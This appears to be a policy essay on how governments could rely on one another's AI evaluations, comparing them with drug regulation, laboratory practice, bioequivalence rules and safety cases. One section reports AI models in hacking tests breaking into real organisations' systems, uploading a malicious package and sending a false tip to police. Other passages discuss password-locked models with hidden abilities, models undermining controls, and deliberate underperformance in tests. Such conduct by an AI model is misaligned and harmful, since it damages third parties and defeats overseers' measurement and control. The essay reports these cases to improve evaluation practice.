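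An institute might be able to share useful evaluation results without sharing the most dangerous material. The Frontier Model Forum puts detailed methods in the same tier as full descriptions of the threats, but a ministry deciding whether hospitals can use a model needs to know how many attempts the model had, how hard the evaluators tried and what they concluded. It has little need for a detailed account of how someone might build a weapon. A common format could put the threat descriptions in their own section, so that an institute could send the methods and conclusions to many more governments than it would trust with the full report.

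## Rules of conduct and proof of competence

In May 2014, French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences' laboratory in Hyderabad. The Indian company ran bioequivalence studies of generic medicines for drug makers. Its staff measured the drug in volunteers' blood and recorded electrocardiograms to check that the volunteers were well. The inspectors looked at nine trials and found that in every one, staff had passed off one person's electrocardiogram as another's.

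The European Medicines Agency then reviewed more than 1,000 products that companies had tested at the site, counting each form and strength separately. About 300 had enough evidence from elsewhere. In January 2015 the agency recommended that EU countries suspend approvals for the other 700 or so, although a country could keep a medicine on sale for a time if its patients had no good alternative. France and Germany had begun suspending approvals the month before. GVK disputed the findings, and nobody found that the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work.

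The heart tracings weren't part of the evidence that the generics matched the originals. But several employees had taken part in the copying over at least five years, so the agency no longer trusted the blood results from the same site. A reviewer reading the dossiers would have had little chance of noticing, because the trials followed a standard design and a false tracing can be filed under the correct heading. Any country outside Europe that had relied on a European review of one of these generics had the same problem with its own approval.

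### What the three practices require

GVK's staff broke the rules of Good Clinical Practice (GCP), which covers trials in people. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) covers safety studies in laboratories and animals, and GMP covers factories.

| | GMP | GLP | GCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main international texts | The guides of WHO and PIC/S, a network of inspectorates; ICH Q7 for active ingredients | The OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice | ICH E6 |
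| Typical rules | Written instructions for every step, a record of every batch, and a quality unit that can reject a batch | One named director for each study, calibrated instruments, an archive, and quality staff who don't work on the study | Approval by an ethics committee, informed consent, and a trial that follows its protocol |
| What an inspector might do | Pick one batch and trace it back to the deliveries of its ingredients | Follow one number from the final report back to the instrument that produced it | Compare the reported results with the patients' hospital records |

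The OECD describes Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) as covering a laboratory's whole daily activity, down to the layout of its storage rooms, but GLP does not specify which studies a scientist should run. American regulators wrote the first detailed GLP rules in the 1970s, after they discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had invented results from animal studies.

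Many of the rules concern records. Staff must write down and sign for each result when they get it, and any correction must leave the old figure readable. Suppose a technician quietly tests a poor batch of tablets up to five times and records only the first pass in the notebook. With a 30% chance of passing each test, the batch will get through about 83% of the time, like the model with five attempts at a hacking exercise. An inspector can catch the technician by comparing the notebook with the instrument's electronic log, which shows every run.

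Inspectors see only a sample of the records over a few days, so they may miss problems. GVK's staff had been copying tracings for years before anyone noticed.

### Accepting another country's safety studies

Under a 1981 decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data, member governments of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, must accept a laboratory safety study from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and GLP. A second decision, in 1989, set out how governments recognise one another's checks on laboratories, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021). Non-member countries have been able to join the system since 1997, and the OECD lists seven that take full part: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

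Suppose a laboratory in Bangalore feeds a new chemical to rats for 90 days under the relevant test guideline. India's monitoring authority inspects the laboratory and audits some of its studies. A regulator in Germany can't demand a new study just because the first one took place in India. The German regulator can still interpret the results differently and restrict the chemical, since it has to accept only the data, not the conclusion drawn from them.

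The German regulator has probably never visited the laboratory, so it depends on the Indian inspectors, who must therefore be checked too. A country from outside the OECD joins provisionally and becomes a full participant only after its programme for monitoring laboratories passes an OECD evaluation.

The usual estimate is that the system and related OECD work save governments and companies €309 million a year. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the savings in OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, and the calculation for them is simple. Companies introduce about 11 new pesticides a year, each costs €21.5 million to test, and they sell each in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumes that without a common system, each region after the first would reject 35% of the data, and the company would have to repeat those tests:

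11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 = €207 million

Disinfectants, industrial chemicals and shared paperwork bring the total to €318 million, and running the programme costs only €8 million.

The 35% is the weakest number. It comes from surveys of companies, which have reason to value the system highly, although the OECD thinks it conservative. If regions would have rejected only 20%, the saving on pesticides would fall to €118 million. But the estimate leaves out medicines, even though the system covers their animal studies. It also can't separate the benefit of GLP from that of the test guidelines, because a study needs both to qualify.

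### Similar rules, separate inspectors

The United States and the EU had more trouble with factory inspections. In 1998 they signed an agreement that included an annex on recognising each other's GMP inspections, but they never fully implemented the annex. Both sides continued to inspect some factories with strong records within the same year.

The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) describes US and EU quality standards as "essentially harmonized". But EU law leaves each member state some discretion in how it carries out inspections, so the FDA decided to assess every national inspectorate individually.

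The FDA began in 2014 by observing the EU's audit programme, in which auditors from two countries examine the inspectorate of a third. It first watched auditors from Britain and Norway at work in Sweden, according to RAPS (2017). The auditors use 78 indicators based on those of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), and they accompany local inspectors into factories. The FDA then assessed each inspectorate itself, reading its conflict-of-interest rules, samples of its inspection reports and its inspectors' training records.

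An inspectorate needed legal powers, enough money, trained inspectors who could recognise a dangerous practice, and the means to act on what they found, but it didn't have to work the way the FDA does. The EU assessed the FDA in turn and approved it in mid-2017.

Recognition took effect on 1 November 2017, but only for the countries that the FDA had finished assessing. Germany was added in June 2019, and Slovakia came last, on 11 July, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Assessments for veterinary medicines continued until May 2026. The agreement still doesn't cover inspections for human vaccines. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories elsewhere in the world, case by case.

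The two sides also had to be able to share the evidence. Until 2012, American law barred the FDA from giving foreign governments certain trade secrets from inspections without the company's written consent. The FDA can now share them without that consent once it has certified that the other government will protect them.

Either side may still inspect a factory itself, and may reach a different decision from the same report. The FDA accepts that two competent inspectors who visit the same factory at different times can report different findings.

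The drug industry would like more countries to skip duplicate inspections. *Advancing GMP inspection reliance*, a position paper from the industry's international federation, IFPMA, calls convergence of the rules helpful but not a prerequisite. It wants authorities to accept a certificate or report from an inspectorate that belongs to PIC/S or that WHO has listed as meeting its highest standards. Companies have an interest in this proposal because it would save them money. But it depends on someone having assessed the inspectors, which PIC/S and WHO have already done for dozens of authorities.

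### Measuring a known sample

An inspection shows whether a laboratory has sound procedures. Giving it a sample to measure and comparing its result with the true value tests whether its measurements are right.

A reference material is a substance with a property that experts have measured carefully, such as a powder they have certified as 99.8% pure. A chemist who measures the powder and gets 101.8% knows that the instrument reads two percentage points too high, and can correct it before testing any tablets.

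In a proficiency test, an organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories and doesn't tell them the value. Suppose the tablets contain 100 mg of a drug, and the organiser considers a standard deviation of 1 mg reasonable for competent work. It scores each laboratory by the distance from the true value, in standard deviations:

z = (reported value − true value) / standard deviation

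A laboratory that reports 98.9 mg has a z-score of −1.1, which is acceptable. One that reports 103.4 mg has a z-score of 3.4. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and a score beyond 3 is a failure, because a competent laboratory would score beyond 3 only about three times in a thousand.

Europe's official medicines laboratories regularly take part in proficiency tests. The results are also used in accreditation, in which an outside body examines a laboratory and certifies that it is competent to do particular kinds of measurement. Accreditation bodies normally expect to see them. One weakness of the tests is that staff who recognise the sample may take more care with it than with ordinary work. The tests also do little against fraud, since GVK's staff might well have measured a known blood sample perfectly.

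### AEF-1 and its gaps

AI evaluation has no standard like GLP that inspectors enforce. The closest is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published on 4 December 2025. The research group Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 deals mainly with the relationship between an evaluator and the company whose model it tests. For example, the company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

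The evaluating organization fills in the checklist itself, and the questions have gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that one question covers only staff who work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, not those who left the company last month or have a job offer from it. During METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still correctly answered "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own published disclosures, but a foreign official who read only the checklist would not have learned of the talks.

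Older fields have long had stricter rules on competing interests. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. The American Heart Association also counts ties to a company's competitors, and bars people with such ties from voting on the recommendations affected. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose an ownership stake held by a competitor of the company they evaluate but, as Bak-Coleman reads it, does not forbid that competitor from controlling them. He gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI has chosen as an assessor and in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

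A few more questions would easily close these gaps. It would take more work to cover what GLP covers, such as who is responsible for a test, how staff check the equipment and who reads the records afterwards. The Network already advises evaluators to keep full logs, but nobody inspects them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access much like that of its own staff (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

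The table compares three of these projects. The terms come from the evaluators' own announcements and reports, including METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some details of METR's work come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and some details of Apollo's come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

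| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Effort | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
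| What the company can have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depend on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

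METR and Transluce took no payment, although the companies supplied computing resources. OpenAI had to approve Transluce's staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI projects but thinks they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged staff. Two months later, the Forum's chair accepted less access than that. Transluce describes the project as a first step and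 expects broader access in 2027.

The evaluators have used their freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set.

A relying authority would still have difficulty using the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss, which helps, but a ministry in Lusaka can't check the reasoning. Public versions of GMP inspection reports have redactions too, but the FDA can get the full report from a German inspectorate. The full version of Transluce's findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and not to any foreign government.

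The ministry would therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and would want some proof of its competence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

### Auditors and who might accredit them

Outside auditors will soon be more common. AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six of them have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments are voluntary, but an Illinois law requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent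 audit every year from 2028. Illinois is the first American state to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An auditor compares what a company does with a standard, so the audit is only as demanding as the standard. A GMP inspector who finds that a factory has no cleaning record can cite the rule it broke, but an AI auditor who finds that nobody checked a test environment before a run may have no rule to cite, except perhaps the company's own. Researchers have proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. According to the security firm RockCyber, they recommend the lowest level as a baseline for the leading developers and consider the top two not yet feasible.

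Nobody accredits these auditors either. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, because companies currently choose who assesses them. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence it should require of outside evaluators, and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

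A shared scheme would save governments a lot of work. If each of the Network's ten members had to assess the other nine before relying on them, as the FDA did with the EU's inspectorates, they would need 90 assessments. An arrangement like the OECD's would need only ten. An eleventh member would add 20 assessments under the first approach and one under the second.

### Tests that reached the real internet

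Four incidents at Anthropic show what rules of conduct might cover. The company was testing its models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation. Because of a configuration mistake, the test machines were connected to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic disclosed the incidents between July and September 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly blames the models, which discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

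In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The company took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

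Evaluators already knew that they should isolate a test machine. The failure was in carrying this out, and better questions or a fuller report format would not have prevented it. A laboratory-practice standard for AI could include rules like these:

- One named person is responsible for each test.
- Before every run, and after any change of settings, someone tries to reach an outside address from the test machine and records that the attempt failed.
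- A separate program, which the model can't alter, stops the run if any traffic gets out.
- A colleague who didn't work on the test reads a sample of the logs within a few days.
- The final report lists everything that departed from the plan.

The connection check takes minutes and would probably have caught the mistake behind the hacking incidents. Reading the logs promptly might have cut the two months to a few days. For tests that need the internet, evaluators would have to use a list of permitted sites instead of complete isolation.

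The mistake can also make scores misleading. A model that attacks a real server instead of the practice one may fail the exercise despite being very good at hacking. On another test, a model with an open connection could look up the answers and score too high. Readers could not detect either error from the published percentage. They know about these incidents because Anthropic looked for them and published them, and a company that never checked its logs would have had nothing to disclose. GLP makes such checks compulsory, and inspectors verify that they took place.

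### Could a model serve as the known sample?

An organiser could test evaluators much as chemists are tested, by asking them to measure a model whose scores the organiser already knows. A model with openly available weights (the numbers that training produces) would work well because every institute could download it and use a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to confirm that the copies are identical. Each copy would also stay the same, so later training couldn't expose it to the test questions.

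Suppose five experienced institutes run the model on the same 400 questions, with the same settings, and agree on a score of about 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between institutes. A new institute runs the test and reports 51%. Its z-score is −4.5, so something is wrong. Perhaps the institute set the answer length limit too low and cut off 15% of answers before the model had finished, which alone would reduce 60% to 51%. The same exercise could reveal a faulty marking program or a mistake in loading the model.

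The known score would have to be a range because a model's answers vary by chance, as chemists' measurements do. The organiser would also have to keep the range secret, or a careless institute could adjust its settings until its score fell within it.

Elicitation is harder to test this way because a model's "known" score is only the best that anyone has managed so far. A tablet contains a fixed amount of drug, so a laboratory that reports too much has made an error. An institute that gets 70% from a model on which everyone else got 60% may have made an error, or it may be better at drawing out what the model can do.

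An organiser could get around this by hiding an ability in a model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability without the password. In a proficiency test, the organiser might know that a model solves 70% of a set of problems with the password and 20% without it. An institute that got 65% without the password would have shown real skill, and one that reported 20% would have failed. The problems could be harmless, such as school mathematics, so the organiser could invite institutes that it wouldn't trust with questions about weapons.

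An artificially hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one that a real model fails to show. Results would also go out of date, because an institute that did well with a simple chatbot in March might struggle in October with an agent that works for hours. The organiser would need a mixture of reference models, with new ones at least every year. Institutes could start with existing models, though, for the more routine work of running a test and marking the answers.

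## How much evidence is enough for a decision

An evidentiary standard is a rule for what kind and amount of evidence is enough for a decision. Without one, a regulator can trust the laboratory, understand the report and accept every number in it, and still not know whether to approve the medicine. Similarly, a school nurse needs a test method to take a child's temperature and an evidentiary standard to decide whether it is high enough to send the child home.

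### A rule that works in most countries

The evidence standard for generic drugs is the most portable in medicine. Makers of generics submit a bioequivalence study of blood levels instead of repeating the original drug's trials.

ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024) describes the usual study for comparing an ordinary generic tablet or capsule with the original. At least 12 healthy volunteers take both products in random order, waiting after the first until the drug has left their bodies. A laboratory measures the drug in their blood over time to determine the peak level and total exposure. For each of these, the company divides the generic's average by the original's and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the ratio. The generic passes if both intervals lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

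The limits look lopsided because they apply to a ratio. If the generic's level is 80% of the original's, the original's level is 125% of the generic's, since 1/0.8 = 1.25.

In an invented example, a company tests its generic on 24 volunteers, and one person's blood levels vary by about 20% from dose to dose. Statisticians calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale:

ln(ratio) ± 1.72 × 0.198 × √(2/24)

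Here 1.72 is the standard multiplier for a study of this size, and 0.198 is the 20% variation on the logarithmic scale. If the ratio is 95%, the interval runs from 86% to 105% and the generic passes. The table compares this case with two others.

| Generic | Volunteers | Variation from dose to dose | Ratio to the original | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 20% | 95% | 86% to 105% | Passes |
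| B | 24 | 20% | 87% | 79% to 96% | Fails |
| C | 12 | 30% | 95% | 76% to 118% | Fails |
| C, larger study | 24 | 30% | 95% | 82% to 110% | Passes |

Generic B fails even though its measured ratio is above 80%, because the true ratio could be below 80%. Generic C may be as good as A, but its maker ran too small a study to show it. Uncertainty counts against the company, so it has a good reason to run a careful study.

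ICH also recommends single doses, usually on an empty stomach, because these conditions tend to show differences between two products most clearly. A company may not drop a volunteer's result just because it is extreme.

The guideline doesn't cover how regulators decide on approval, and each country's laws determine which original product a generic must match. ICH accepts that a generic can therefore pass against one region's original and fail against another's. If the original sold in another region gave blood levels 8% higher, generic A's ratio there would be 88%, with an interval from 79.7% to 97%, and it would narrowly fail.

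### Weighing benefit against risk

New medicines have no equivalent of the 80% and 125% limits. The regulator has to judge whether the benefit is real and whether it outweighs the harm, and a side effect that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug.

Officials of the EMA and the FDA compared their agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new medicines between 2014 and 2016. According to Paquet, the agencies agreed on 91% of first decisions and on 98% after companies resubmitted applications or obtained a re-examination. They still disagreed on only two drugs, corifollitropin alfa for fertility treatment and ataluren for a muscle-wasting disease. The EMA approved both and the FDA approved neither (Brennan 2019, *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*).

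The agencies most often reached different outcomes because they disagreed about whether the drug worked, according to the EMA. The second most common reason was that they had seen different clinical data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so by the time the EMA reviewed a drug, it might have data from an extra trial or longer follow-up. Brennan notes that when the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, the company had usually sent it data that the EMA had received during its first review. Some of the early disagreement therefore arose because the agencies reviewed the same drug at different times.

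Some of the 91% agreement would be expected by chance, because both agencies approve most of what they review. Two agencies that each approved 90% of applications at random would agree 82% of the time. Shared guidelines are also not the only reason for the agreement beyond chance. The agencies have had joint working groups for years, and EMA attributes the high agreement to more dialogue since 2003.

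Regulators that agree to approve a drug can also disagree about the terms. Of the 25 cancer applications in the study, the FDA gave 12 an accelerated approval, which rests on early evidence. The EMA used its nearest equivalents for only seven.

Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, looked at 36 uses of new cancer drugs that the FDA approved first, through its expedited route, between 2019 and 2023. By the end of January 2025, the EMA had approved 28 of them, Australia's regulator 20 and Japan's 15, 14 of them through its standard route. Companies may never have applied for some of the others, so a missing approval isn't necessarily a refusal. Where the agencies relied on the same trials, they agreed on what to measure, but the EMA often considered a broader group of patients or data with a later cutoff date, typically by about four and a half months.

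*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) lists 185 drugs that only the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 and 42 that only the EMA did. The same caution applies to these longer lists, but the paper's examples of real disagreement are more informative. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The EMA had much the same data but did not accept that fewer plaques meant patients would do better.

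### One study of 28 patients

The agencies disagreed again over Yartemlea, a drug for a dangerous complication of stem cell transplants in which tiny clots block small blood vessels and damage organs. The FDA approved it in December 2025. The EMA recommended refusal in June 2026 and confirmed that recommendation on 15 October after a re-examination, according to EconoTimes' *EMA Panel Confirms Recommendation to Refuse Omeros’ Yartemlea* (2026).

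Both agencies had the same main study, in which 28 adults received the drug, with no comparison group. FDA reports that 61% responded, meaning their blood tests improved and either their organs worked better or they needed no transfusions. It also cites 19 patients who received the drug outside the trial, about two-thirds of whom responded.

EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Yartemlea (narsoplimab)* (2026) lists the agency's objections. The trial had no comparison group and the patients were also taking other medicines, so reviewers could not tell which treatment had helped, or whether some patients would have recovered anyway. The company had changed the study while it was under way. Published studies of other treatments showed similar results. The EMA also had data on 43 patients from outside the trial, but these had no comparison group either.

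The company, Omeros, tried to fill the gap by comparing patients' survival with that of similar people who had not taken the drug. It reported a statistically significant benefit when it reapplied to the FDA, according to HCPLive (2025). The EMA thought the comparison unreliable, presumably because the two groups may have differed in unrecorded ways. Omeros complains that the EMA's committee never gave an expert group the individual patient data, which the group wanted outside specialists to examine. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its complaint would be fair if the data could have changed the experts' minds.

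The agencies differed mainly over whether a small study without a comparison group can be enough when the disease is rare and often fatal and no other drug is approved, so a better report format would not have settled the disagreement.

Regulators that share methods still seem to reach opposite conclusions in a few percent of final decisions, mostly over whether the drug works. They disagree much more often about how early to approve a drug and for which patients.

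### Where developers draw the line

AI developers have written their own evidentiary standards. Most leading companies have a policy that names dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it, or sometimes before developing it further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, including biological and chemical weapons. The table compares its "High" threshold for these weapons with the matching threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The OpenAI threshold is shown as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

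| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| What they could do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| How much help counts | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Significant" help |
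| Evidence that a model is below the threshold | Automated tests with warning scores, then closer study by experts if necessary; an internal group advises | Tests with a serious effort at elicitation, which leave the model "sufficiently far away" |

The thresholds describe nearly the same person and plan, but neither policy specifies how much help is "meaningful" or "significant". Two companies could agree that a model raised volunteers' success rate from 20% to 30%, as in the earlier uplift example, and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. The policies also don't specify how sure a company must be that its model has crossed it.

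GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts how Anthropic's first policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards and promised a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a long section on Risk Reports and their review by outsiders. METR's doubts about an early-warning threshold, mentioned earlier, show how much such reports depend on judgement.

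The EU's Code of Practice normally requires a developer to define measurable tiers of capability for each large-scale risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case testing fails to draw out the model's full capabilities or the model is later improved. But the developer chooses the tiers and the size of the margin, and the Code doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. The AI Office can challenge the developer's choices, but it has no official figure to compare them with.

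### Why a low score is weak evidence

A drug company has to show that its drug has an effect, so running a trial carelessly usually hurts the company. Suppose a drug cures 50% of patients and a placebo cures 30%. A trial with 100 patients in each group will probably detect the difference. If the company runs the trial badly and half the patients forget to take the drug, the cure rate in the drug group will drop to about 40%, and the trial will probably miss the effect.

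An AI developer often has to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If its staff spend one afternoon trying to get weapons advice out of the model and fail, the result favours release. Better prompts, more attempts or a longer time limit could only make the result worse for the company, so even honest staff have less reason to keep testing.

Part of the problem is chance, which statisticians can handle. If a model fails a task in all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker with a 6% chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 95% of the time. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

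Evaluators could borrow the rule for generic drugs. A bioequivalence study also tries to show that something is absent, in this case an important difference between two products. A small study fails because its confidence interval is too wide. An AI standard could likewise require the upper confidence limit, instead of the score, to fall below the threshold. A developer who ran 50 attempts would then find it harder to pass than one who ran 300.

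More attempts would not fix poor elicitation. If a model succeeds 40% of the time with a good prompt and never with a bad one, an evaluator who uses the bad prompt a thousand times will put the upper limit on its success rate at 0.3%. The extra attempts only make the wrong answer look more precise. Bioequivalence studies have a similar weakness, because a volunteer who hides the tablet under the tongue will seem not to absorb the drug. ICH recommends checking volunteers' mouths, but AI evaluators have no check that simple for poor elicitation.

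Developers have sometimes dealt with the problem by reversing the burden of proof, taking precautions when they could not rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. More recently, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its models had reached "Critical", its highest level, for hacking. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

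This is a sensible default, and it resembles the treatment of generic C, whose maker hadn't provided enough evidence. But it works only if the company admits that its tests are inconclusive, and the company usually decides for itself whether they are. As models improve, developers may also find that they can rule out very little. A ministry in Lusaka would then learn that the company was unsure about every new model, which wouldn't help the ministry choose between them.

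### Making a low score more convincing

One remedy is a safety margin. Suppose experts think a model would give a novice real help if it solved 60% of a set of laboratory problems, and outsiders have raised the scores of similar models by up to 15 points after release. An institute therefore sets its limit at 45%. If the best result it gets from the model is 41%, the model passes.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses a safety margin. Its evaluators set an "alert threshold" below the level that worries them, so that they have time to react before a later model reaches that level. Toxicologists have used margins for much longer. They conventionally divide the highest dose that did not harm animals by 100, allowing a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people.

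It is hard to choose the size of the margin. Toxicologists can compare their factors with decades of data, whereas the 15 points in the example come from a few older models, and a new tool might add 30. Equal gains in test points also don't always mean equal increases in danger, because the last few problems may be the ones that matter most to someone building a weapon. A very wide margin would be safer but would restrict many harmless models. Anthropic avoided the problem by writing "sufficiently far away" instead of giving a number, so outsiders have no specific margin to check.

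Another remedy is to test whether enough effort went into elicitation. An institute can report its best score after each 20 hours of work. If the scores are 22%, 31%, 34% and 35%, further work of the same kind probably won't add much. A reader would have less confidence in an institute that stopped after 20 hours, or whose score was still climbing when the money ran out. Organisers could also check evaluators' skills by seeing whether they can find the hidden ability in the password-locked models described earlier.

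A plateau can still be misleading. The institute may have spent 80 hours refining prompts when a better search tool would have improved the model's results more. A model might also deliberately underperform during tests. These checks take substantial resources, so a small institute might be unable to meet a minimum of 80 hours for every dangerous capability, even if the London institute could do so easily.

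The most ambitious proposal is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms in Britain have to write them. For a model that supposedly can't help a novice make a biological weapon, the argument might run as follows:

1. A novice would need help with at least one of several difficult steps.
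2. The test problems are no harder than those steps.
3. The model fails the problems even when skilled people try hard to draw out its abilities.
4. Users could not improve the model enough after release to change the result.

A foreign reader can challenge each claim separately. A biologist can dispute the second without knowing about AI, and an elicitation specialist can dispute the third without knowing biology. Neither could find much to dispute in a score of 41% alone. The reader can also see that good evidence for one claim can't make up for poor evidence for another. If the four claims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%.

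The main objection is that the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors, and that those involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could easily do the same.

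A safety case also doesn't set a standard for how convincing its argument has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's policy. It finds the proposed safeguards against misuse reasonable, but says it is very unclear "what level of assurance would suffice".

The three remedies work better together. A safety case needs a margin and some proof of elicitation effort to support its third and fourth claims, and both are easier to judge as part of an argument than alone. Independent reviewers with the time and access to look for flaws would also help. For now, a relying authority should probably give more weight to a modest claim supported by all of this than to a confident claim that a model is "below the threshold".

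### A common threshold or a common scale

Governments tolerate different risks. One with strong laboratories and a large AI industry may accept a model that another would restrict. Both can still use the same evidence if it shows how dangerous the model is, not just whether it passed someone else's test.

For drugs where a small change in dose can do harm, the EU narrows the bioequivalence limits for generics to about 90% and 111%. Generic A's interval of 86% to 105% would pass the ordinary rule but fail this one. A regulator can apply either rule to the same study because the report gives the interval. If the report gave only the conclusion "bioequivalent", the stricter regulator would have to ask for the data.

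A large uplift study might find that a model raises novices' success rate by 9 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval of 4 to 14. A cautious government might require the top of that interval to be below 10 points and so restrict the model, while a more tolerant one might require only that it be below 20 and allow the model. Neither has to adopt the other's threshold or repeat the study. But if the developer reports only that the model is below "High", the cautious government can't tell whether the model meets its threshold.

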